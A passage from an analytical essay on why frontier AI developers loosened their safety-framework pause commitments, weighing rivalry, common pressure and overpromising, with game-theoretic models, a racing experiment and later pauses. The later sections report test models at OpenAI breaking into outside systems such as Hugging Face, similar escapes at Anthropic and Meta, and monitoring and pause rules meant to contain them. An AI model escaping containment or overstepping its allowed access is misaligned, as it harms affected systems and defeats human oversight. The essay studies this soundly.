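The timing of legal requirements is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's change to its pause commitment. Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and neither legal regime had a fixed deadline near 24 February. OpenAI also put its regulatory material in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026, and left its Preparedness Framework unchanged.

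Anthropic published five versions of its framework, most of them minor, between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Every day in that period was within about three weeks of one of them, so any rival that revised its framework that spring would have appeared to move together with Anthropic, even if the timing was a coincidence.

Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024 in response to its own experience. It reported that it had completed a round of tests three days later than its three-month interval allowed, and that the new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also concluded from its first year under the policy that it needed "more flexibility". Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code existed yet, so at least this loosening was not prompted by a legal deadline.

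An incident can also prompt a revision. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. New monitoring at OpenAI added about 20% to its computing costs, which suggests stricter practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolating models in closed test environments during research and monitoring them closely when staff use them. Neither source establishes which commitments a rewritten framework would tighten or loosen, and Zhu's collection does not include a rewritten version. A new version would be worth comparing with the earlier text, because a revision that follows a serious incident might break the pattern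 of the previous two years.

### Military changes as a separate series

The military changes started earlier. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, Anthropic and Meta followed with their own changes, and Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. All four companies had therefore begun to open their rules to military work before the first of the four main pause dates. These changes were also spread over about thirteen months, too long for a six-month window, although Meta and Google acted only three months apart.

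The companies also changed their rules on high-risk models and on military use in different orders. Meta was the last of the four to change its rule on high-risk models but had made its military exception seventeen months earlier. Anthropic ended its unilateral pause commitment on 24 February 2026 and refused the Pentagon's terms the same week. If a single change of attitude had driven both kinds of loosening, a company would probably have loosened both sets of rules at about the same time.

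The closest match in timing was at Google. Bloomberg reported the removal of Google's weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, the same day Google DeepMind published the version of its safety framework that made a hold optional. Both changes happened within one corporate group, so their timing is not evidence of whether separate companies moved together.

Several developers took later military steps on the same day because the Pentagon chose the dates. It announced awards to four developers on 14 July 2025 and classified-network agreements with eight companies on 1 May 2026. These dates show that several companies were willing to sell to the military by then, but not that they became willing at the same time.

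The Future of Life Institute reports the military reversal and the retreat on pauses side by side, but the two series of changes together span 27 months, from January 2024 to April 2026, far too long to count as one event.

Anthropic has since tightened some of its general rules. In autumn 2026 it revised its usage policy for the first time in more than a year, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. *Anthropic’ten radikal adım*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that the new policy extends the ban on weapons development to control software and to the components that make a weapon act, including those for drones. The policy also bans tracking people without their consent, live or through past data, and requires autonomous physical systems to have a qualified operator who can stop them. Government customers may have separate terms, as the Pentagon did, so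 the stricter policy does not necessarily restrict them further.

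## How to tell a common cause from independent decisions

The dates of the revisions do not establish or rule out a shared cause, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Several developers could have loosened their safety frameworks because of common outside pressure or in response to rivals. They could also have decided independently, in which case each company had its own reasons and would have made the same change even if the others had not changed their frameworks. Finally, the companies could have agreed to coordinate their changes.

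| Explanation | Order of changes | Stated reasons | Wording | Provisions that change | Developers outside the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | No pattern | Each company's own tests, costs and products | Unrelated | Different ones at each company | Change about as often as the rest |
| Common pressure | Soon after the event, in any order | The same event or condition | Similar only if the pressure supplies the words, as a statute does | Those the pressure bears on | Do not change |
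| Response to rivals | One company leads and others follow | What a rival did or failed to do | Echoes of the leader's text | Those the rival changed | Change less if they do not compete with the leader |
| Agreement | Together, or in a planned sequence | The agreement, or a pretext | Matching terms | Those agreed on | Do not change |

Agreement is the least likely of the four explanations. Companies usually need an agreement to do something that would hurt a company that did it alone, such as raising prices or slowing down. Loosening a pause commitment gives a company more freedom whatever its rivals do, so it doesn't need their agreement. The main reason to coordinate would be to share the criticism, and companies with that aim would hardly have spread their changes over a year.

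Open agreements between developers also look different from the safety framework revisions, which have no common text or date. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) discusses one such agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on safety controls and audits. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all signed it on 29 September 2026.

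### Why similar conduct does not identify its cause

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described the reflection problem. Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another, or because they are similar and face the same conditions. An observer cannot tell which from the group's average behaviour, just as someone who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell whether a person moves the reflection or the reflection moves the person.

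Suppose each developer loosens its framework by the amount of outside pressure plus half the average loosening in the industry. If the pressure is three units, the average loosening is six, because three plus half of six is six. If the developers ignored one another and the pressure was six units, the average would also be six. An observer who knows only the average can't tell whether the developers influenced one another. To find out, the observer needs to measure the pressure separately or find developers who felt it but had no rivals to respond to.

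The first frameworks, for example, could have resulted from rivalry or from government pressure. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks within eight months, which looks like a response to a rival. But the British government also set out in 2023 which safety processes such frameworks should contain, as Zhu notes, and Google DeepMind published its framework shortly before the Seoul summit.

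In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways that organisations in the same field become alike. Governments and others that the organisations depend on may force them to. Organisations that are unsure what to do may copy those that seem successful. Professionals with the same training and contacts may bring the same ideas to different employers. The third is easy to miss in this case. A small circle of specialists writes and reviews safety frameworks, and if they came to think that firm pause commitments were a mistake, several companies might drop those commitments without watching one another and without any identifiable event prompting the change.

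American courts face a similar problem in antitrust cases when competitors raise prices at the same time. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy claim cannot proceed on parallel conduct alone. The plaintiff must also allege facts that suggest an agreement, such as contacts between the companies or conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

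### A pause that each company makes only with the other

A game with invented numbers illustrates the problem Anthropic describes. Developers A and B each decide whether to pause. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, and neither would gain by breaking it, since continuing alone is worth only 3. But if B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so A will continue too. Both companies pausing and both continuing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

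Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will pause. Pausing is then worth 4p to A, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. A pauses if p is above two thirds. At 80%, pausing is worth 3.2 and continuing 2.8, so A pauses. Any of these events would change its decision:

- B weakens its pause commitment, and A lowers its estimate to 60%. Pausing is now worth 2.4 and continuing 2.6. A drops its pause in response to a rival.
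- A new government opposes pauses, and both companies lower their estimates to 60%. The sums are the same, but the cause is common pressure.
- A finds that a safeguard it would have to build during the pause is more expensive than expected, which takes half a unit off the value of pausing whatever B does. With its estimate still at 80%, pausing is worth 2.7 and continuing 2.8. A has made an independent decision.

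In each case A ends its pause, and B then has a reason to end its pause too. An observer sees that both companies have ended their pauses but can't infer which event came first. More than one explanation can be correct. If A's costs rise and B then follows A, the change began as an independent decision and spread as a response to a rival.

### An experiment on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

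In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

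From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time when the maximum risk was 90% and 55.8% when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted a lower rate at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The researchers had also expected each player's taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices, but it did not.

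The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This is consistent with players responding to their rivals, but the researchers looked for the pattern only after their predictions had failed, and they describe it as an association, not a causal effect. In another analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimate is much smaller and falls just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore be another instance of the reflection problem, coming from pairs in which both players were aggressive throughout.

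The effect named in the title is weaker still. In the two most detailed analyses, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a round in which they alone had chosen Unsafe, players who were further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

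The experiment also differs from the pause game above, where a company would continue only if it doubted that the other would pause. In the experiment, a player is tempted to break mutual restraint even when certain that the rival will keep to it. With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe about 27. But in a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player can beat a rival who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe once. That choice carries a setback risk of under 7% and is worth about 103 units on average.

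The experiment's results make it plausible that people match the risks a rival takes. They are weak evidence about companies, because companies have boards, lawyers and reputations, and because the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it. The Future of Life Institute, which accuses developers of retreating on pauses, funded part of the work.

### When one company holds back alone

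Gan's model includes the risk that the experiment leaves out, a catastrophe that ruins every company. In the model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to use for making their models more capable. A developer that uses more reaches very advanced AI sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of catastrophe for all three.

Each developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least this amount:

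N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of developers, r the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the minimum is about 8.3% a month in accumulated hazard, not percentage points of probability. The first term is N times r because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second term reflects that a head start improves one developer's odds of winning at the others' expense. Under a rule that slows all three equally, nobody gains a head start and the developers together count the whole danger, so the minimum falls to r, or 0.25%.

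In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers reach very advanced AI in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one developer adopts the slow pace, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every developer.

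In the model, one developer's restraint achieves only 27% of what the common rule would, but it still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. The rivals also slow down in this scenario, whereas Anthropic feared that careless developers would set the pace. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small enough, they speed up in response to small amounts of restraint. The model therefore supports Anthropic's view that joint action is much better than acting alone, but not the stronger view that a company achieves nothing by pausing alone.

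The figures are illustrations, not estimates. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that developers in the model would spend half their computing power on research. Because Gan chose the numbers to produce racing, the model cannot show that competition caused it.

Gan calculates how much of the gap between racing and the common rule closes when he removes the contest for the prize. The share is 91% if he removes the contest first, but 39% if he first makes each developer account for all the danger it adds. When causes reinforce each other, there may be no single correct figure for how much competition contributed.

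Competition can also act as a common pressure. In the model, adding a third developer raises each company's minimum from 5.0% to 8.3%, and all of them spend more on research without copying anyone. If a strong new competitor made several real companies loosen their frameworks, the record would look the same. A response to rivals is clearly distinct from common pressure only when a company reacts to something specific, such as another company's revision.

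### Reasons, wording and provisions

Anthropic gives three reasons for version 3.0, and each fits a different explanation. Its tests gave ambiguous results, which would have been a problem even without competitors. It faced an "anti-regulatory political climate", which other developers faced too. And it found some of the stricter requirements very hard to meet "unilaterally", partly because rivals had not accepted them. Anthropic attributes the change to all three together. Jared Kaplan put more weight on competition. Gallagher reports that he told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

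Anthropic's published reasons are fairly good evidence that competition influenced it, but a company chooses which reasons to publish, and saying that rivals would not stop sounds better than saying that stopping would cost too much. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses are weaker evidence because they describe what each company may do if a rival's model has poor safeguards, and do not identify any rival whose revision prompted the change.

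The order of the competitor clauses fits imitation. Google DeepMind made its protocols depend on other developers in February 2025, OpenAI added its adjustment clause in April 2025, and Anthropic tied its delays to competitors in 2026. But the wording doesn't fit, because Google DeepMind wrote one loose sentence, OpenAI a permission with four conditions, and Anthropic a duty that applies in two situations. It also counts against imitation that Google DeepMind deleted its sentence five months after OpenAI added its clause.

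The most likely case of imitation is letting developers compare their models with rivals' when deciding whether to release them. OpenAI's framework has allowed this since April 2025 and Google DeepMind's since September 2025. Zhu found no such provision in Google DeepMind's previous version. Five months is about long enough for Google DeepMind to have noticed the idea and drafted its own version. But Google DeepMind already compared its models with widely available ones when it set security levels, so it could have extended its own idea.

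The changes are spread across many provisions, which looks more like independent decisions than a common cause. The twelve revisions Zhu traced contain 480 material changes, including new commitments. They include 86 changes to governance, 69 to thresholds and the timing of tests, and only 60 to what a company must do after a test result, the category that covers pauses. If pressure against pausing had been the main cause, the changes should have been more concentrated in that category. The companies also moved in opposite directions on some subjects. For example, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later.

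Common pressure explains the military contracts much better. One customer, the Pentagon, asked several companies for the same thing, supplied the phrase "all lawful uses" and chose the dates of the announcements, so the companies could have arrived at similar wording without copying each other. But this pressure cannot explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta opened their rules to military work in 2024, because the Pentagon only began insisting on the phrase in September 2025. It also doesn't determine how a company responds, since Anthropic refused the same demand.

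### Developers outside the pressure

The five developers in Zhu's collection without a second labelled version are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia. If the American political climate had been enough to make companies loosen their frameworks, it should have affected Amazon and Nvidia too. Neither published a new version, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation.

The lack of a new framework version at some companies is only weak evidence against a common cause, because these companies may have had little reason to revise. A pause commitment doesn't constrain a company until one of its models comes near the threshold, and a company with a vague framework has few commitments to loosen. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere's framework the lowest score of the twelve they assessed. A company can also change its framework without announcing a new version, as Magic did when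 it replaced its benchmark figures.

Naver is a more useful comparison. It is a South Korean company, so American politics should affect it less than it affects American developers, and it has no known Pentagon contract at stake. Yet it also loosened most of the existing commitments it changed. Naver was probably not responding to the pressure that Anthropic describes, so a framework can loosen without that pressure. The evidence is limited because only an English summary of Naver's first framework is public.

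A good comparison needs companies with similar models and similar promises but different exposure to one pressure, and twelve developers offer few such pairs. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, faced the same problem when comparing six systems for governing AI. Oversight looked weaker where the AI was more capable, but those systems may also have had weaker designs for unrelated reasons, and Rost concluded that six cases could not separate the two explanations.

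### Promises that were too strong from the start

Each company may have promised too much in its first framework and later corrected its own mistakes. Nobody had written such a document before, and the companies had to specify safeguards for models that did not yet exist. On this reading, similar companies made similar mistakes and discovered them by using the frameworks.

Anthropic's own account supports this. The company writes that it recognised from the beginning that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve, so it made a promise it expected to be unable to keep alone. When governments did not help, it could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

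If companies loosened their frameworks only because they had overpromised, a company's first revision should remove most of the excess and later ones should loosen less. Zhu's figures allow a rough test. In the six traced revisions that were a company's first, 109 of the 142 materially changed commitments (77%) became looser. In the six later revisions the share was only slightly lower, at 121 of 164 (74%). Without Anthropic, the share falls from 73% in first revisions to 63% in later ones, which fits the prediction somewhat better. Anthropic loosened a larger share in version 3.0 than in its first revision, although it had had more than two years to find its mistakes.

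A defender of this reading can reply that a company discovers it promised too much only when a model comes close to triggering the promise. The pressure on Anthropic not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold is consistent with this reply. That pressure grows as models improve, so later revisions could loosen as much as early ones. But the leading developers' models improved at roughly the same time, so technical progress would be a common pressure even if each company was correcting only its own text.

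Overpromising is also hard to distinguish from competition, because whether a company promised too much depends on what its rivals do. A one-year pause might ruin a company if its rivals kept going but do it little harm if they paused too. Neither explanation fits well when a promise was easy to keep. Anthropic dropped its promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and OpenAI weakened its promise of access for outside researchers. Neither promise was plainly impossible to keep, and maintaining the list would hardly have slowed Anthropic down. A simpler explanation for such changes is that the companies wanted more freedom.

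In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts. They argued that investors and providers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. Anthropic did later loosen its commitments, but that doesn't confirm their explanation, because a company that had overpromised would be expected to do the same. Their explanation also fits Google and Meta less well, since both loosened some commitments even though they can pay for much of their AI work with profits from other businesses.

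### Anthropic's revision and the Pentagon talks

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework on 24 February 2026, three days before its talks with the Pentagon collapsed. The two events may be connected, since the company was under government pressure when it gave up its best-known safety promise, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

The evidence is mostly against a causal link between the Pentagon's demand and version 3.0. Anthropic was already discussing the idea internally in January 2025, about eight months before the demand, so the demand can't have been its origin. The pause commitment also did not concern the contractual limits in dispute. If version 3.0 was a concession, it was one the Pentagon is not known to have asked for, and Anthropic refused what the Pentagon had demanded.

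The close dates are also weaker evidence of a connection than they appear, because the dispute had lasted since September and a revision published at any time in those five months would have seemed related to it.

Pentagon pressure could still have affected the publication date or some of the final wording, because the board approved the text shortly before Anthropic published it. Anthropic's post on version 3.0 does not mention the Pentagon, but a company negotiating with the government would have good reason to leave that out. Even a denial would be weak evidence, since the company would probably deny a link whether or not one existed.

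### Records that would decide the question

Most of the evidence that could separate these explanations is inside the companies. The most useful records would be these:

- Dated drafts and board papers for each revision. A draft that predates an event rules out that event as its origin. Anthropic's drafts from January 2025 would also reveal whether competition was already the main argument.
- Internal messages about other companies' frameworks. If Google DeepMind's staff discussed OpenAI's April 2025 text while writing their own comparison with rivals' models, that would be good evidence of a response to rivals.
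- Messages between companies, and minutes of meetings they attended together. These are the likeliest place to find an agreement.
- Test results and cost estimates for the safeguards that a company dropped. Overpromising becomes more convincing if the company had concluded that a safeguard was out of reach whatever its rivals did.
- The full correspondence between Anthropic and the Pentagon, only part of which became public in the lawsuits. Any reference to the safety framework before 24 February would reopen the question of a link.
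- Records from the five developers that published no new version. A company that considered loosening its framework and decided against it would be a much better comparison than one that never discussed it.

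## Pauses made without a written duty to pause

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions to stop or delay work after models under test at both companies had broken into outside computer systems. The companies could later reverse these decisions, whereas a promise to pause binds a company even if it would later rather continue.

Both companies had loosened their written pause commitments by then. If they paused anyway, the loosening may matter less than critics feared. That depends on whether their safety frameworks still required the pauses and on who decided when work could resume.

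### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Immediately after the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared the workloads one by one. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause covered its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, the model that had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

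By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had resumed, under tighter controls, the work it had paused for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

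Forlini adds, correctly, that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. But that commitment explains only part of what OpenAI stopped. In August OpenAI had decided only that Astra "may" have Critical capabilities. It suspended Astra work that did not meet its strictest security rules and let some compliant training go ahead. If Astra already counted as Critical, the framework required a full halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The new security rules may have been that standard, though OpenAI did not describe them that way.

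The framework did not require the two-week pause, because it has no rule that stops training after a security breach. A promise to halt at Critical would not have stopped the model that broke into Hugging Face, which was not Astra. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because the company had underestimated its capabilities, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said in remarks that Constantin reports.

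On 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, OpenAI began a phased release of Astra to businesses. It now said the model had crossed the Critical threshold, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The framework allows such a release if OpenAI's own leadership judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

OpenAI stopped work again later in September. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also dropped plans to launch Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did worse in safety tests.

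Both September steps have some basis in the framework, which requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model even during development. If OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards were failing, continuing would have violated the framework. But OpenAI describes the September pause as its own choice, made without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

The pause was temporary, and OpenAI announced more powerful models in the following months (Punto Informatico, *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*). By 22 November, OpenAI was publishing measurements for GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model.

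### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The word "general" seems to leave room for releases to selected customers. The training delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it if it is not satisfied in January with its progress on safety and security. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

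Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not appear to have required the delay. Chief executive Dario Amodei did not base it on either of the policy's conditions, a significant lead or careful competitors. He stressed how close the race is, writing that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model*). He also described the delay as proactive and denied that an incident had caused it. Anthropic therefore slowed down in a close race without any assurance about its rivals, a situation in which the 2026 version of its policy allows it to continue.

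A six-week delay suggests that Anthropic can exercise some restraint on its own, though it doesn't refute the company's argument from competition, which is much stronger for a pause of a year. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after they had begun trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence against Hermle and Leicht's prediction that investors would not tolerate costly safety commitments.

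Amodei has not returned to the old promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a kind of pause commitment, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it would take effect only if Anthropic's leaders changed their minds, so no outsider could establish that the condition had been met.

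### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August, OpenAI was writing a new Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company planned to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures in one document covering both training and release. It did not say whether it would keep its promise to halt development at the Critical level. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the new framework, and news reports on its November proposals do not mention one.

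That promise to halt matters more now that OpenAI has a Critical model. In 2025 it covered a hypothetical system, but it now applies to OpenAI's main product, and more capable successors will probably reach the same level. A new version might replace the halt with a long list of safeguards and let development continue. Under Zhu's rule for mixed changes, that would loosen the commitment even though OpenAI would have more to do than before.

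OpenAI already has one pause rule outside its framework. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is more exact than most pause clauses in the frameworks because it has a trigger, a deadline and people responsible for acting. But it only stops a single run or evaluation, not the development of a model. OpenAI can probably also change the rule without publishing the change, because SB 53 requires developers to publish changes to their frameworks but not to every internal procedure.

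### A limit that every developer would share

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that all developers commit to limits on how capable their models may become until developers can understand and monitor the models better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely options has a perplexity of 10. If it always predicted the right token with certainty, its perplexity would be 1.

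OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this figure, which one calculates as follows:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a score of about 2.3, and a perplexity of 1 corresponds to zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw what it considers transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

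Developers would agree on a first limit and on a milestone they must reach before any of them exceeds that limit. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. They would then set further limits. This is an if-then commitment like those in the first frameworks, except that every developer would make the same one.

Perplexity alone would make a poor trigger. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it measures only the first stage of training. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved by late 2025. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with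 other measurements, which would help if they captured the gains from those later stages.

The scores are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test data, and OpenAI's come from a fixed sample of its internal code. Companies can compare scores if they use the same data, as Microsoft AI has shown. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, backed the proposal and published a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026).

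OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in a post on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and said these limits could rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

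### Conditions on rivals' conduct

In August, Altman attached no condition to OpenAI's pause. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". In September he said that competition with other American companies could not justify recklessness, but stressed that slowing down did not mean stopping.

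OpenAI paused in September without waiting for its rivals. In November it cited the cost of that pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without losing ground, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposed limits would work only if other developers accepted them, and Pachocki's essay did not put any into force at OpenAI itself.

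Anthropic wants legislation that would bind its rivals. Amodei's outline includes risk assessments, independent testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. Public agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one.

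Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this waiting period without waiting for a law or for its competitors. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the time Amodei wants the law to require. There may be technical reasons to start with a short trial, but the gap also suggests that Anthropic will accept less restraint while its rivals are free to go faster.

The closest thing to a shared text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence from September. Altman describes it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices, and suggests that perplexity could be part of them. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Neither mentions a duty to pause, and the accord is voluntary, so it does not replace the commitments the companies removed from their frameworks.

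### Whether restraint survived the loosening

The companies arguably kept the substance of their old promises. OpenAI accepted delays to its research and suspended work that no threshold required it to suspend. Anthropic delayed a model before training had begun, when no test result could have triggered a pause. Discretion also has an advantage over a written trigger, because a company can use it when something unforeseen goes wrong. If OpenAI had followed only its capability thresholds in July, it could have kept training the kind of model that had just broken into Hugging Face.

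Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considers the August pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. If the time is enough, it makes little difference to safety whether a company's framework required the pause.

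But a company that pauses by choice also decides how long to pause. Axios cautions that there is no guarantee OpenAI or Anthropic will wait long enough, and that whether they do depends partly on market pressure. OpenAI decided which Astra work to suspend and when the model was ready for release, and it may have judged correctly. The 2023 beta's rule on grades after safeguards was crude, but it would have given outsiders a result they could ask to see.

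A written promise to pause is also supposed to work before an accident. OpenAI paused in August after one, when it obviously needed to repair its security and reputation. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of lasting restraint because, by its own account, no incident prompted it. Still, the company was under unusual public pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company might be less willing to delay once such criticism fades.

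Without a written duty to pause, the decision also depends on who makes it. By August, several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. The Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which evaluated models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each area of risk report to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Even if the denial is accurate, a change in staff can change how a company uses its discretion, whereas a published rule stays the same until the company revises it.

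The pauses therefore show that both companies are willing to stop some work for weeks. They are much weaker evidence that either would pause for many months or while a rival took the lead, which are the cases the old promises were meant to cover. Anthropic will face a harder choice in January if its security is still inadequate and its competitors have kept training. Extending the delay then would be stronger evidence that it has kept the substance of its promise than anything it did in November.

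### Tightening after a shared event

The tightening of late 2026 is easier to connect to common pressure than the earlier loosening is, because it followed a known event. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how AI labs thought about scaling safely. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes in their own tests, so several developers had reason to reconsider their practices at about the same time, even if none was watching the others.

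The companies' stated reasons fit this explanation less well. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its post it listed the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

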